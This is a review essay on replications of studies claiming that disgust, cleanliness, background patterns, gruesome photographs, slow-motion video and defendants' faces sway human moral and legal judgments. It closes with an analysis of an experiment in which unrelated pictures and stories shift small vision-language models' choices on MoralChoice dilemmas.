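### Clean hands and innocent acts

*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) repeated both cleanliness experiments with materials that Schnall supplied. The samples were large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting effects of the original size. With 208 students, the clean words produced d = −0.01, where a negative number means milder verdicts. With 126 students, hand-washing produced d = 0.01. In the original study, washing had appeared to make people noticeably more lenient about a story of someone taking a wallet (d = −0.79). In the replication, the difference was −0.11, well within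 the range of chance.

The replication differed from the original in using American rather than British students and in having the sink next door to the room where they judged the stories. Schnall also objected that so many of the American students had chosen the harshest ratings that there was little room for a difference to appear. Johnson and colleagues rejected this in a rejoinder. Her point is fair about scales in general, since a verdict at the top cannot get harsher, but this effect was supposed to make verdicts milder, and people at the top have plenty of room to move down.

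Another weakness of the cleanliness hypothesis was that researchers disagreed about whether feeling clean made people's moral judgments harsher or more lenient. Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues reported in 2010 that it made them harsher, because a clean person feels virtuous and looks down on others. A theory that allows either result predicts very little, because it can be made to fit almost any finding afterwards.

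The moralization hypothesis took longer to be tested properly because most experimenters had asked only about acts that were already wrong. Landy and Goodwin found 13 studies of neutral acts, with an average effect of d = 0.21, though the unpublished studies showed no significant effect. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* (2020) reports two experiments designed to test the hypothesis. The first asked 87 people about neutral acts only, and the second compared neutral and wrong acts in a sample of 510. Disgust did not make either kind of act seem worse.

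A non-significant result can leave open whether there is no effect or the study was too small to detect one. To address this, the 2020 paper uses Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By the usual convention, a factor between 3 and 10 in favour of "no effect" counts as substantial evidence for it, and both experiments reached that standard.

Some failed replications are much less informative. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese experiment in which writing about a disgusting memory had seemed to make verdicts much harsher, by d = 0.88 on their calculation. They analysed data from 498 people recruited online and found differences between −0.05 and 0.03. But participants who wrote about vomit and rotten food reported no more disgust at the end than those who wrote about an ordinary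 day at home. The experiment shows that this writing task does not reliably induce disgust online, and provides little evidence about whether disgust would have changed people's verdicts if they had felt it.

The same objection does not apply to most of the other failures. In nearly all the experiments Landy and Goodwin collected, the researchers had confirmed that their method produced disgust, either beforehand or during the study.

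### A second meta-analysis finds a larger effect

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and reported that disgust makes moral judgments harsher, with an average effect of g = 0.40. This is almost four times the average that Landy and Goodwin had found, and standard tests showed no clear publication bias. Someone who compared only these two averages would conclude that the evidence again favoured amplification.

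However, the two teams averaged different kinds of studies. Landy and Goodwin included only experiments in which the researchers caused the disgust. Of the 101 studies in the newer analysis, 49 are correlational studies that measure how disgusted people are, or how easily they become disgusted, and compare this with how harshly they judge. Such a correlation can arise without disgust amplifying moral judgments. Someone with strict moral standards may notice unwashed neighbours and dog mess on the pavement more than others do, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also contribute, since it is associated with being easily disgusted and, in some circumstances, with wanting harsher punishment.

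Salvo and colleagues separate studies of trait disgust, a person's general tendency to feel disgust, from studies of state disgust, which is disgust felt at the time. The trait studies averaged 0.54 and the state studies 0.30. The state figure is a more direct test of the amplification hypothesis, but it doesn't come only from experiments. There were 49 correlational studies and only 40 trait studies, so at least nine of the 61 state studies must have been correlational.

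The effects shrink or vanish in several of the groups that most resemble the founding experiments:

| Group of studies in Salvo and colleagues | Number of studies | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 101 | 0.40 |
| Trait disgust | 40 | 0.54 |
| State disgust | 61 | 0.30 |
| Disgust from tastes, smells, sights, sounds or touch | 17 | 0.41 |
| Dirty or polluted surroundings | 7 | 0.05 |
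| Washing, or reminders of cleanliness and dirt | 21 | 0.00 |
| Undirected disgust, judgments of other people | 8 | −0.03 |
| Disgust directed at others, judgments of other people | 12 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to incidental features. When the disgust had no target and participants judged somebody else's behaviour, the average effect was practically zero. When the disgust was directed at other people, the effect was large. Salvo and colleagues interpret this as showing that disgust has more effect when the feeling and the judgment are both directed at other people. But disgust at a person may already include disapproval of that person, which is the confusion Landy and Goodwin warned about.

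The average effect of 0.41 for sensory disgust is the best remaining evidence for amplification, but it depends heavily on which studies are included. Salvo and colleagues searched for papers up to October 2021, and their list includes the original bitter-drink experiment but not the 2020 replication by Ghelfi and colleagues or the 2020 experiments on neutral acts. The replication had 1,137 participants and found an effect close to zero, while the 17 sensory studies in the average had 1,770 participants in total. The average of 0.00 for washing may also be misleading, because it may combine studies in which cleanliness made moral judgments milder with others in which it made them harsher.

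Landy and Goodwin also sought out unpublished work, while Salvo and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English, which they acknowledge could introduce publication bias. Their tests for this bias check whether smaller studies tend to report larger effects. In their collection, the trait studies were on average more than twice the size of the state studies and also had larger effects, so combining the two could hide that pattern.

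Salvo and colleagues also used a broader set of outcomes, counting attitudes to gay people and political groups, feelings of guilt, and behaviour such as volunteering or trusting others, along with ratings of how wrong an act was. Their results varied so much between studies that they advise caution in interpreting the average. Their average of 0.40 is therefore a poor estimate of how much a bad smell changes moral judgments, though it fairly summarizes a general association between disgust and morality.

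The large preregistered experiments deserve the most weight on that narrower question, because the researchers fixed their plans in advance and would have made the results public whatever they were. These experiments suggest an effect between zero and about a tenth of a standard deviation. The debate is still open, and *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a review, sets out several possible ways to reconcile the conflicting findings. But most of those findings concern people's general sensitivity to disgust and their reactions to immoral acts, where the case for a connection is stronger.

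### Good moods, pleasant smells and noise

Psychologists have also tested the effect of pleasant feelings. In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed people either a short comedy clip or a dull documentary, then asked them about the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Those who had watched the comedy were more willing to approve of pushing him. The clip made no such difference in the version where someone only has to flip a switch. Valdesolo and DeSteno reasoned that a good mood had offset the unpleasant feeling that normally makes people reject the push.

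Follow-up studies suggest that "positive mood" is too broad a description. Nina Strohminger, Richard Lewis and David Meyer compared two pleasant emotions in 2011. Amusement made people more accepting of acts such as the push, but elevation, the warm feeling that comes from hearing about someone's goodness, made them less accepting. If only pleasantness mattered, both emotions should have shifted judgments in the same direction. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues reported in 2018 that happy participants gave less weight to moral rules, such as the rule against killing, but the same weight to consequences. These studies support the idea that some pleasant feelings matter, but because they changed the original method, they do not settle how large the original effect was.

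Besides improving participants' mood, a comedy clip may suggest to them that the session isn't very serious. A participant who then treats the footbridge dilemma as a joke may approve of pushing the man without having changed any moral view.

The studies of cinnamon rolls and lawnmowers often appear in the same lists, but they measured whether people helped someone, not their moral judgments. Noise may make people hurry on or fail to notice that someone needs help, even if they still think helping is right.

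A few disgust experiments also measured something other than moral judgment alone. The two largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's collection came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Disgusted players rejected unfair offers more often. Rejecting an offer probably involves a moral judgment, but it is also a decision about one's own money. Without the three studies that used economic games, the overall effect drops from 0.11 to 0.08.

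At least two studies have used sounds to test whether disgust changes moral judgments. Angela Seidel and Jesse Prinz reported in 2013 that the sound of vomiting made purity violations seem much worse (d = 0.92) but had no such effect on other acts. An unpublished experiment with recordings of burping and vomiting, which Landy and Goodwin include in their meta-analysis, found no similar effect.

### Where each finding stands

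Two of the original findings have had only weak follow-up tests. A 2011 experiment by Bieke David and Bunmi Olatunji trained people to associate the word "part" with disgust, a method close to hypnosis, and found no significant change in their moral judgments. Landy and Goodwin list two later studies of foul smells, with effects of 0.10 and −0.04, but each had fewer than 60 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

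| Finding | Original result | Later test | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hypnotic flash of disgust makes wrongdoing seem worse | Wheatley and Haidt: d = 0.53 and 0.25; 45 and 63 people | Conditioned disgust at a word: d = 0.11; 61 people | Weak support |
| A foul smell makes verdicts harsher | Schnall and colleagues, 2008: d = 0.75; 120 people | d = 0.10 and −0.04; 58 and 54 people | Unresolved, with no large test among these studies |
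| A dirty desk, a disgusting memory or a film does the same | Schnall and colleagues, 2008: d = 0.13, 0.04 and 0.27 overall | The 2016 replication found no special effect on people who notice bodily sensations | Little support |
| A bitter drink makes verdicts harsher | Eskine and colleagues, 2011: d = 1.09 against water; 57 people recruited | Ghelfi and colleagues: g = 0.10 against water, −0.05 against a sweet drink; 1,137 people | Not replicated |
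| Clean words or washed hands make verdicts milder | Schnall, Benton and Harvey, 2008: d = −0.60 and −0.85; 40 and 43 people | Johnson and colleagues: d = −0.01 and 0.01; 208 and 126 people | Not replicated |
| Disgust makes innocent acts seem wrong | Wheatley and Haidt: d = 0.81; 63 people | *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*: evidence for no effect; 87 and 510 people | Evidence against |
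| Comedy makes people readier to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge | Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2006: more approval after a comedy clip | Amusement raised approval, elevation lowered it | Plausible for amusement, not for good moods in general |
| Pleasant smells increase helping, and noise reduces it | More help near the smell, less near a lawnmower | Not a test of verdicts | No direct bearing on moral judgment |

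## Did what people saw change their verdicts?

A vision-language model cannot smell a filthy room or taste a bitter drink, so the human experiments most like the tests on models are those in which researchers changed only what people saw. In one, the researchers changed the pattern behind the text, and the pattern had nothing to do with the case. In others, they changed the colour of an autopsy photograph, the speed of a video or the defendant's face, where it is harder to say what counts as evidence.

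### A checkered background

In *“Black and White” thinking*, Zarkadi and Schnall (2012) gave 111 visitors to a psychology website the Heinz dilemma, a story Kohlberg used to study moral reasoning. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A pharmacist charges more than Heinz can afford for a drug that would save her, so Heinz steals it. Participants rated the theft from 1 (right) to 7 (wrong).

The story appeared on black and white checks, on plain grey, or on blue and yellow checks. Zarkadi and Schnall predicted that the black and white checks would bring to mind the idea of "black and white" thinking and push people towards the ends of the scale. The blue and yellow checks were there to rule out an effect of contrast in general. For each person, they measured

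extremity = |rating − 4|,

the distance from the middle of the scale. Someone who answers 2 and someone who answers 6 both have an extremity of 2.

Average extremity was 1.73 on the black and white checks, 1.22 on grey and 1.14 on blue and yellow. The average rating hardly differed between the three groups (3.51, 3.54 and 3.24). If the effect was real, the black and white checks made Heinz's defenders more approving and his critics more disapproving, and the two changes cancelled out in the average.

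In a second experiment, 130 people rated the morality of six issues, such as adultery and littering, and again gave more extreme answers against a checkered background than against a grey one. Zarkadi and Schnall warned that even the floor tiles in a courtroom might bias the people deciding a case.

Vezirian, Sarda and colleagues (2025), in *“Black-and-White” thinking*, repeated the Heinz experiment with 8,602 French speakers and found no effect of the background. Two closer replications in English, with 365 and 215 people, also found no effect, which counts against the objection that the effect depends on a figure of speech familiar to English speakers. The original difference between the checkered and grey backgrounds was about half a standard deviation. With 365 people divided evenly between three backgrounds, an effect that large would almost always show up.

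The replications did not cover the six social issues, and FORRT's *“Black and White” thinking*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. The second experiment has therefore not been retested. It relies on the same proposed mechanism, though, and there is now little reason to expect that mechanism to work.

### Photographs of the victim

A photograph of a murder victim, unlike a checkered pattern, can be evidence. But the redness of the blood or a third view of the same wound may add nothing to what the jury already knows. Researchers study how such photographs affect verdicts by running mock trials, in which volunteers read or watch a summary of a case and give a verdict. All the volunteers learn about the injuries, but only some see the photographs.

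In the best-known experiment, Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff (1997), in *Impact of Graphic Photographic Evidence on Mock Jurors' Decisions*, gave 120 students the transcript of a murder trial with colour photographs of the victim, black-and-white photographs or none. Both photograph groups returned guilty verdicts about twice as often as the group without photographs. True (2026), in the student literature review *How a Classic Psychological Study Contributed to the Understanding of Graphic Evidence*, reports rates of 57.5% with colour and 50% with black and white. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between colour and black and white is three people. All three groups felt equally sure that they had acted fairly, so jurors' own reports are a poor guide to whether a photograph influenced them.

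Comparing gory photographs with no photographs cannot separate the effect of gore from the effect of having a picture at all. In 2006, David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty added a group that saw neutral pictures of the crime scene. Of their mock jurors, 8.8% convicted without pictures, 38.2% with neutral pictures and 41.2% with gory ones, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007). There were 102 participants, so these percentages correspond to 3, 13 and 14 people out of 34. Nearly all of the increase came with the neutral pictures, and Bright concluded in UNSW's *Gory details sway jurors convict* that both neutral and gruesome photographs can make a conviction more likely. Perhaps any picture makes an account easier to imagine and so easier to believe. The neutral pictures in Shaw and colleagues' experiment on models also help separate the effect of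 a picture's content from the effect of having a picture.

Jessica Salerno tried to isolate the effect of colour in her 2017 experiments, which are summarised in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*. All the mock jurors read about the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs, and some also saw gruesome photographs, in colour or in black and white. In the first experiment, with 193 people, the gruesome colour photographs increased disgust, which in turn increased convictions, but the same photographs in black and white did not. The second experiment, with 354 people, broadly repeated this pattern.

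This looks like a clean demonstration of an incidental feature at work, since the colour and black-and-white versions showed the same wounds. But the direct comparison between them was only marginally significant in the second experiment. In *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses*, a later study of a civil case with 211 mock jurors, Salerno and Phalen (2020) found no significant difference between the two versions in emotions or verdicts, and merged the groups. The effects in Salerno's earlier experiments were also strongest among people who notice their bodily sensations, but that trait did not matter when psychologists retested it with other sources of disgust.

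Gruesome photographs also influenced some jurors when shown in black and white. In the second 2017 experiment, Salerno varied the strength of the defence case. Jurors high in bodily awareness normally convicted less often when the defence was strong, but they responded less to its strength after seeing gruesome photographs, whether in colour or black and white.

### What disgust explains

Saying that disgust mediated the effect means that the photographs were associated with more disgust, and more disgust with more guilty verdicts. This pattern can be statistically significant even when the groups' verdicts barely differ. Salerno could randomly assign the photographs but not the disgust, so the disgust may partly reflect what jurors already believed. A juror who already thinks the defendant is guilty may feel more disgusted for that reason, which is the elicitation hypothesis.

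van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025), in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, reviewed nine experiments on this question. Six had tested disgust, and three of them found that it linked the photographs to the verdicts. The reviewers trust those three more, partly because Salerno's two had the only adequately sized groups in the review. General bad feeling played no such part. Anger mostly did not either, although in the 2006 experiment anger at the defendant did, while anger about the event did not. Salvo and colleagues found a similar split between directed and undirected disgust.

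According to the same review, a 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues found that guilty verdicts were more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, but the effect was small. It was larger when gruesome photographs were compared with no photographs.

Two unpublished projects complicate this modest conclusion. Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, tried to repeat the experiment by Douglas and colleagues and found no effect on verdicts. However, participants did not find the supposedly gruesome evidence more gruesome, so the test was weak.

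That objection does not apply to the first experiment by Bean (2020), in *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, a thesis that Salerno supervised. In it, 446 people watched a 27-minute trial video. The prosecution accused a man of cutting his wife's throat, and the defence argued that she had killed herself. Some viewers saw no autopsy photograph, some saw one for half a minute (early or late in the trial), and some saw it for about six minutes. Average disgust rose from 2.76 out of 5 without the photograph to 3.54 with the longest exposure. Verdicts barely moved:

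| Exposure to the photograph | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Brief, early in the trial | 45.8% |
| Brief, late in the trial | 51.9% |
| About six minutes | 50.0% |

The people who saw the photograph longest were clearly more disgusted but hardly more likely to convict. The experiment does not rule out a small effect on verdicts, because the difference between the three photograph groups combined and the control group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In Bean's second experiment, the photographs did increase guilty verdicts through disgust.

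The largest of these experiments used the same murder case. In *White Mock Jurors’ Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, Phalen, Salerno and colleagues analysed 1,261 White participants and varied both the photographs and the victim's race. When their figures for all victims are combined, the conviction rate was 49.5% with no photographs and 57.5% with photographs of the body, an increase of 8 points with a margin of error almost as large. Among those who saw both the body and portraits of the woman alive, 52.2% convicted.

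Comparing the results by race helps test whether the photographs worked as evidence. Every version showed the same knife wound, with the skin darkened when the victim was Black. If jurors were only learning how she died, her race should have made no difference. But photographs of the body raised the conviction rate by about 10 percentage points for a White victim, 13 for a Latina victim and less than 1 for a Black victim. With roughly 100 people in each group, these gaps could be due to chance. The differences in emotion were more certain. The photographs increased anger and disgust when the victim was White or Latina, but not when she was Black.

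Phalen and colleagues may have inflated the differences by dropping 490 recruits who had been shown photographs of the victim but did not report seeing them. No one in the control group could be dropped for this reason, because that group was shown no photographs. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in attentiveness as well as in what they saw.

### How courts separate evidence from distraction

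Judges have to rule on such photographs before they know how the jury will react. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Probative value is how much the evidence helps to establish a fact in dispute. Unfair prejudice is a tendency to make jurors decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. The rule favours admitting the evidence, because the danger must outweigh the probative value substantially, not just slightly.

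The civil case in Salerno and Phalen's experiment shows how the test works. A guardrail cut off a driver's leg, and he sued the manufacturer. Both sides agreed about the injury but disagreed about whether the company had knowingly made the guardrail unsafe to save money. A photograph of the severed leg could not help settle that question, because everyone already knew about the injury. It might have helped in deciding how much money the driver should get.

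The photograph seemed to influence judgments of liability, which it should not have affected. People who saw it felt more disgust, and those who felt more disgust agreed more with the driver's claims about the guardrail and were more likely to find the company liable. The damages they awarded did not change.

Salerno and Phalen describe several cases in which courts faced finer distinctions. In an Alabama case about an injured worker, the photographs showed a construction crane stained with his blood. The defendant argued that a picture without the blood would have shown the state of the equipment just as well, in effect asking for an edited image with the incidental feature removed. The state's supreme court allowed the original photographs because they were relevant to damages. In an Arizona murder case, the appeal court found only four of six photographs relevant but let the conviction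 stand, reasoning that the other two could not have biased the jury further.

Portraits of a murder victim alive are more clearly irrelevant, since they usually don't help show who killed her. Phalen and colleagues mention an exception, in which a picture of a victim in a fur coat and jewellery supported the claim that the motive was robbery. Several US states now require judges to admit such portraits anyway. In the experiment, the portraits made little difference on their own, and 50.6% of viewers convicted.

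Under the legal test, judges weigh what a photograph adds against how far it misleads, but they have to estimate both largely by intuition. A rise in convictions doesn't show that a photograph misled jurors, because it may have persuaded them by informing them. Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue that an emotional reaction to evidence need not interfere with good judgment. Whether it does depends on which emotion the evidence evokes, how that emotion affects deliberation and what deliberation is supposed to achieve. Psychologists can study the first two, but the third is a legal question.

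The most informative experiments therefore test people's beliefs about something the picture cannot show. If a photograph of a leg makes people believe that a company ignored safety warnings, it has influenced them more than its value as evidence justifies.

### Slow-motion video

People can also judge the same footage differently when it plays at a different speed. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported in 2016 that people who watched a violent act in slow motion thought it was more intentional than people who watched it at normal speed. Their first four experiments, with 1,610 participants, used surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in American football. Intent can separate murder from a lesser crime, though a judgment of intent is not itself a verdict.

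Slow motion can be useful evidence because it may reveal a movement too quick to see. But Caruso and colleagues found a less defensible reason for the effect, which was that viewers felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing the footage at both speeds weakened the effect but did not remove it.

All eight experiments came from one team, but Jochim Spitz and colleagues found something similar in 2018. They had 88 elite football referees judge fouls at normal speed or in slow motion. Speed made no significant difference to how accurately the referees recognised a foul, but they gave harsher penalties after slow motion. This supports the general idea in people with relevant expertise, though repeating the murder experiment would test more directly how slow motion affects jurors.

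### The defendant's face

People readily judge character from a face, though a person's looks are rarely evidence of what they did. In a 1975 experiment, Harold Sigall and Nancy Ostrove asked students to sentence a woman for burglary or for a swindle. The attractive burglar got roughly half the sentence of the unattractive one. The attractive swindler was not treated more leniently, perhaps because the students thought she had used her looks to commit the crime. If so, they treated her looks as relevant to one offence and not to the other.

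More recent research concerns how trustworthy a face looks. John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule (2015) collected photographs of 742 convicted murderers in Florida, some sentenced to death and others to life in prison. On average, volunteers rated the faces of the men sentenced to death as less trustworthy. The pattern was similar among people whom courts later exonerated, so it is hard to attribute to guilt showing in the face.

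These comparisons use sentences from real trials, but the faces were not randomly assigned, so the defendants may also have differed in their crimes or the quality of their lawyers. A prison photograph may also partly reflect what has happened to the person since the trial.

Experiments avoid this problem by pairing the same case with different faces. In a 2020 pretest by Bastian Jaeger and colleagues, 320 people found defendants with untrustworthy-looking faces guilty more often. The researchers then tested two ways to reduce this bias. In a study of 979 people, teaching participants about the bias weakened their belief that faces reveal personality, but faces still influenced their verdicts. In another study, 975 people gave a verdict before seeing the defendant's face and could revise it afterwards. Most kept their first verdict, but those who changed it mostly did so in the direction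 the face suggested, and on average the procedure increased the bias.

Facial appearance thus had an influence in several sizeable samples, while most of the effects of disgust lack such support. How much it affects real trials is less certain, because jurors watch a defendant for days and discuss the case with one another, while most of these experiments show a single photograph and collect individual verdicts.

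### Which findings hold up best

Ranked by how well the evidence supports them, with the best supported first, the visual findings stand as follows.

| Visual feature and reported effect | Main evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| An untrustworthy face leads to more guilty verdicts | Jaeger and colleagues: 320, 979 and 975 people; Florida sentences show a related pattern | Good support in experiments, less certain in real trials |
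| Slow motion makes an act seem more intentional | Caruso and colleagues: eight experiments, 4,347 people; similar result with referees | Good support, mostly from one team |
| Photographs of the victim, compared with none, increase convictions | Grady and colleagues' meta-analysis; no effect in Bean's first experiment | Moderate support, and part of the effect may be legitimate |
| Gruesome photographs increase convictions more than neutral ones | Grady and colleagues: small average effect; a gap of one person in the 2006 experiment | Some support for a small effect |
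| Colour photographs increase convictions more than black-and-white ones | Salerno: a difference in one experiment, marginal in the next; none in Salerno and Phalen | Weak support |
| A black and white pattern makes judgments more extreme | Zarkadi and Schnall: 111 people; no effect in Vezirian and colleagues: 8,602, 365 and 215 people | Not replicated |

A viewer can easily mistake the features near the top for evidence. A face seems to reveal character, and a slow movement seems to leave time for second thoughts. The checkered pattern has no apparent connection to Heinz. Six findings are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to expect misleading clues to have larger effects than decoration.

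## Do unrelated emotional pictures change a model's moral choices?

Unrelated pictures change the moral choices of small vision-language models, though unpleasant pictures have only a slightly larger effect than neutral ones. The main evidence is the attached-image experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

### The pictures and the scenarios

The photographs came from OASIS, a set of 900 colour images, most of them from the site Pixabay. *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2016) presented the set as a free replacement for an older one that psychologists could not legally use online. The 822 raters were recruited online in the United States and used seven-point scales. About half rated valence, from "very negative" to "very positive", and the rest rated arousal, the intensity of the response a picture evokes. Each photograph received just over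 100 valence ratings, and the photographs' average valence ranged from 1.11 to 6.49.

Shaw and colleagues excluded photographs of people and animals, which left 420 of the 900. They then removed those that were too extreme and took the ten with the highest valence, the ten with the lowest and the ten closest to the median. They did not match the groups on arousal or subject matter. A photograph of garbage is unpleasant, but it also suggests neglect, and a model could respond to either. The "valence effect" below is therefore the effect of these ten unpleasant photographs compared with the ten neutral ones.

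The scenarios came from MoralChoice, a survey that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues wrote for text-only models and presented in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions. The scenarios draw on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

In each of the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can wait or accelerate into them. GPT-4 drafted 1,142 candidate scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent items, then discarded the scenarios that three annotators judged ambiguous by vote. Some of the remaining scenarios have lower stakes, such as faking a foul in basketball or dealing cards from the bottom of the deck. At least seven of the 28 models in the original survey strongly preferred the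 worse action in those two.

In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions have serious drawbacks. In one, the leader of a revolution expects it to free many people but get others imprisoned or killed. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more in the same style, and kept 680 after checking them.

Shaw and colleagues paired every photograph with every scenario, for 41,010 combinations per model. They averaged the results over both orders of the two options, which matters because Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way options were presented had distorted earlier findings about models' moral views. Scherrer and colleagues had used three question formats as well as both orders, and found that some models' answers depended on the format. Shaw and colleagues used only the A-or-B format,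 so some of the shifts they measured may be specific to that format.

### How far the choices moved

The experiment tested Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 4B. The absolute shift is the average size of the change in probability, regardless of direction. In high-ambiguity scenarios, it ranged from 6.69 percentage points (Qwen with neutral pictures) to 17.30 (Llama with unpleasant pictures). In low-ambiguity scenarios, it ranged from 0.33 to 3.11 points.

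With neutral pictures, Gemma's absolute shifts were 11.45 points in high-ambiguity scenarios and 1.46 in low-ambiguity ones. A constant change in the logits would produce roughly this difference, because it changes a probability much more when the two options are nearly level. A logit change of 0.5, for example, moves a probability of 50% by 12 points but one of 97.5% by only about 1.5. The difference between the two sets of scenarios therefore does not show that pictures matter more in hard dilemmas.

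An absolute shift also doesn't show direction. If a picture raises the probability of an action by 12 points in one dilemma and lowers it by 12 in another, the average absolute shift is 12 and the average signed shift is zero. Gemma's shifts mostly cancelled out in this way. In high-ambiguity scenarios, neutral pictures moved its choices by 11.45 points on average, but the average probability of the first action fell by only 0.76 points.

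Shaw and colleagues tested whether the absolute shifts were greater than zero. In the picture experiment, all of them were, with very small p-values. This is weak evidence, because an absolute value can't be negative, so any change to the prompt that altered the probabilities at all would produce a positive average.

### The effect of any picture and the effect of an unpleasant one

As in the mock trials with neutral crime-scene pictures, the neutral photographs make it possible to separate the effect of adding any picture from the effect of its unpleasantness:

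unpleasant − none = (neutral − none) + (unpleasant − neutral).

Take Llama in low-ambiguity scenarios, where the first action is always the one that follows the moral rule. Llama gave that action an average probability of 99.08% with no picture, 97.90% with a neutral picture and 96.47% with an unpleasant one. In percentage points,

−2.61 = −1.18 + (−1.43).

Adding any picture thus accounts for 1.18 points of the drop, and the unpleasantness of the picture accounts for the other 1.43. The same subtraction gives these results for all three models:

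| Model | Ambiguity | No picture | Neutral | Unpleasant | Effect of any picture (points) | Effect of valence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Low | 97.46% | 97.48% | 96.11% | +0.02 | −1.37 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Low | 99.08% | 97.90% | 96.47% | −1.18 | −1.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Low | 99.36% | 99.50% | 99.04% | +0.14 | −0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | High | 62.75% | 61.99% | 60.01% | −0.76 | −1.98 |
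| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | High | 59.32% | 55.71% | 53.61% | −3.61 | −2.10 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | High | 66.59% | 69.37% | 68.57% | +2.78 | −0.80 |

In high-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant pictures made Qwen 1.98 points more likely to choose the first action than no picture did, a statistically significant difference. But neutral pictures raised the probability by 0.80 points more than unpleasant ones did. The neutral pictures are needed because, without them, a researcher might have concluded that unpleasantness caused the increase.

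In high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is the right one by design, so these signed shifts show that the model's choices changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

In low-ambiguity cases, where one action is morally better, unpleasant pictures made all three models less likely to choose that action than neutral pictures did, and each difference was statistically significant. The drops were small in absolute terms because the models almost always chose the better action. But the probability of choosing the worse action rose by about 50% to 90% in relative terms, from 2.52% to 3.89% for Gemma, from 2.10% to 3.53% for Llama and from 0.50% to 0.96% for Qwen.

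This average drop could come from slight changes in many scenarios or large changes in a few. The difference matters to a user who sees only the model's final answer. If every probability fell from 98% to 97%, no answer would change, but the average would fall by the same amount if one answer in a hundred reversed completely. Shaw and colleagues give an example in which an unpleasant picture led Gemma to give an immoral answer, so at least one answer did reverse.

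Pleasant pictures made very little difference compared with neutral ones. The largest gap was 0.82 points, for Gemma in high-ambiguity scenarios. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant, a gap of 0.09 points for Qwen in low-ambiguity scenarios. With so many prompts, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

The absolute shifts also indicate that the emotional content mattered little. In high-ambiguity scenarios, Gemma's absolute shift was 11.45 points with neutral pictures and 11.97 with unpleasant ones, Llama's was 15.18 and 17.30, and Qwen's was 6.69 and 7.13. Most of the shift that Shaw and colleagues measured in these dilemmas therefore also occurs with a neutral picture, such as a photograph of a wall.

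The effect of adding any picture is harder to interpret than the effect of valence. Shaw and colleagues published no significance test comparing neutral pictures with no picture. The prompts in these two conditions also differ in wording, because the picture prompts include an extra sentence telling the model that it later sees the scene in the image. A text-only prompt with an equally irrelevant sentence would show how much the wording contributed.

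### Stories had larger effects

Shaw and colleagues also tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on thirty short stories, again ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. In one neutral story, "you" come home from a party and brush out an elaborate hairdo. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller relative of the Llama model in the picture experiment. In low-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of choosing the better action from 96.24% to 66.01%. Shaw and colleagues report a drop of 29.69 points, although these two averages differ by 30.23. Neutral stories lowered the probability to 75.06%, so about 21 of the 30 points came from adding any story. The unpleasant content accounts for the other 9 or so, which is still a large effect on choices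 as easy as whether to help someone after a hit-and-run.

The other models moved much less in low-ambiguity scenarios. The gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was 2.31 points for Gemma, 3.36 for Qwen3 4B and 1.14 for GPT-4.1. Two models received both stories and pictures, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model, low-ambiguity scenarios | Valence effect of stories (points) | Valence effect of pictures (points) |
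|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −2.31 | −1.37 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | −3.52 | −1.43 |

Unpleasant stories thus had roughly twice the effect of unpleasant pictures. But the stories averaged 941 characters, far longer than the scenarios that followed them, and unlike the photographs, they could include people behaving badly. So the comparison does not show that words generally have more influence than images.

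In high-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-4.1's gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was 3.14 points, similar to Gemma's 3.67 and Qwen's 3.48. In low-ambiguity scenarios, it still chose the better action with a probability of 98.59% after unpleasant stories, partly because those scenarios were so easy for it.

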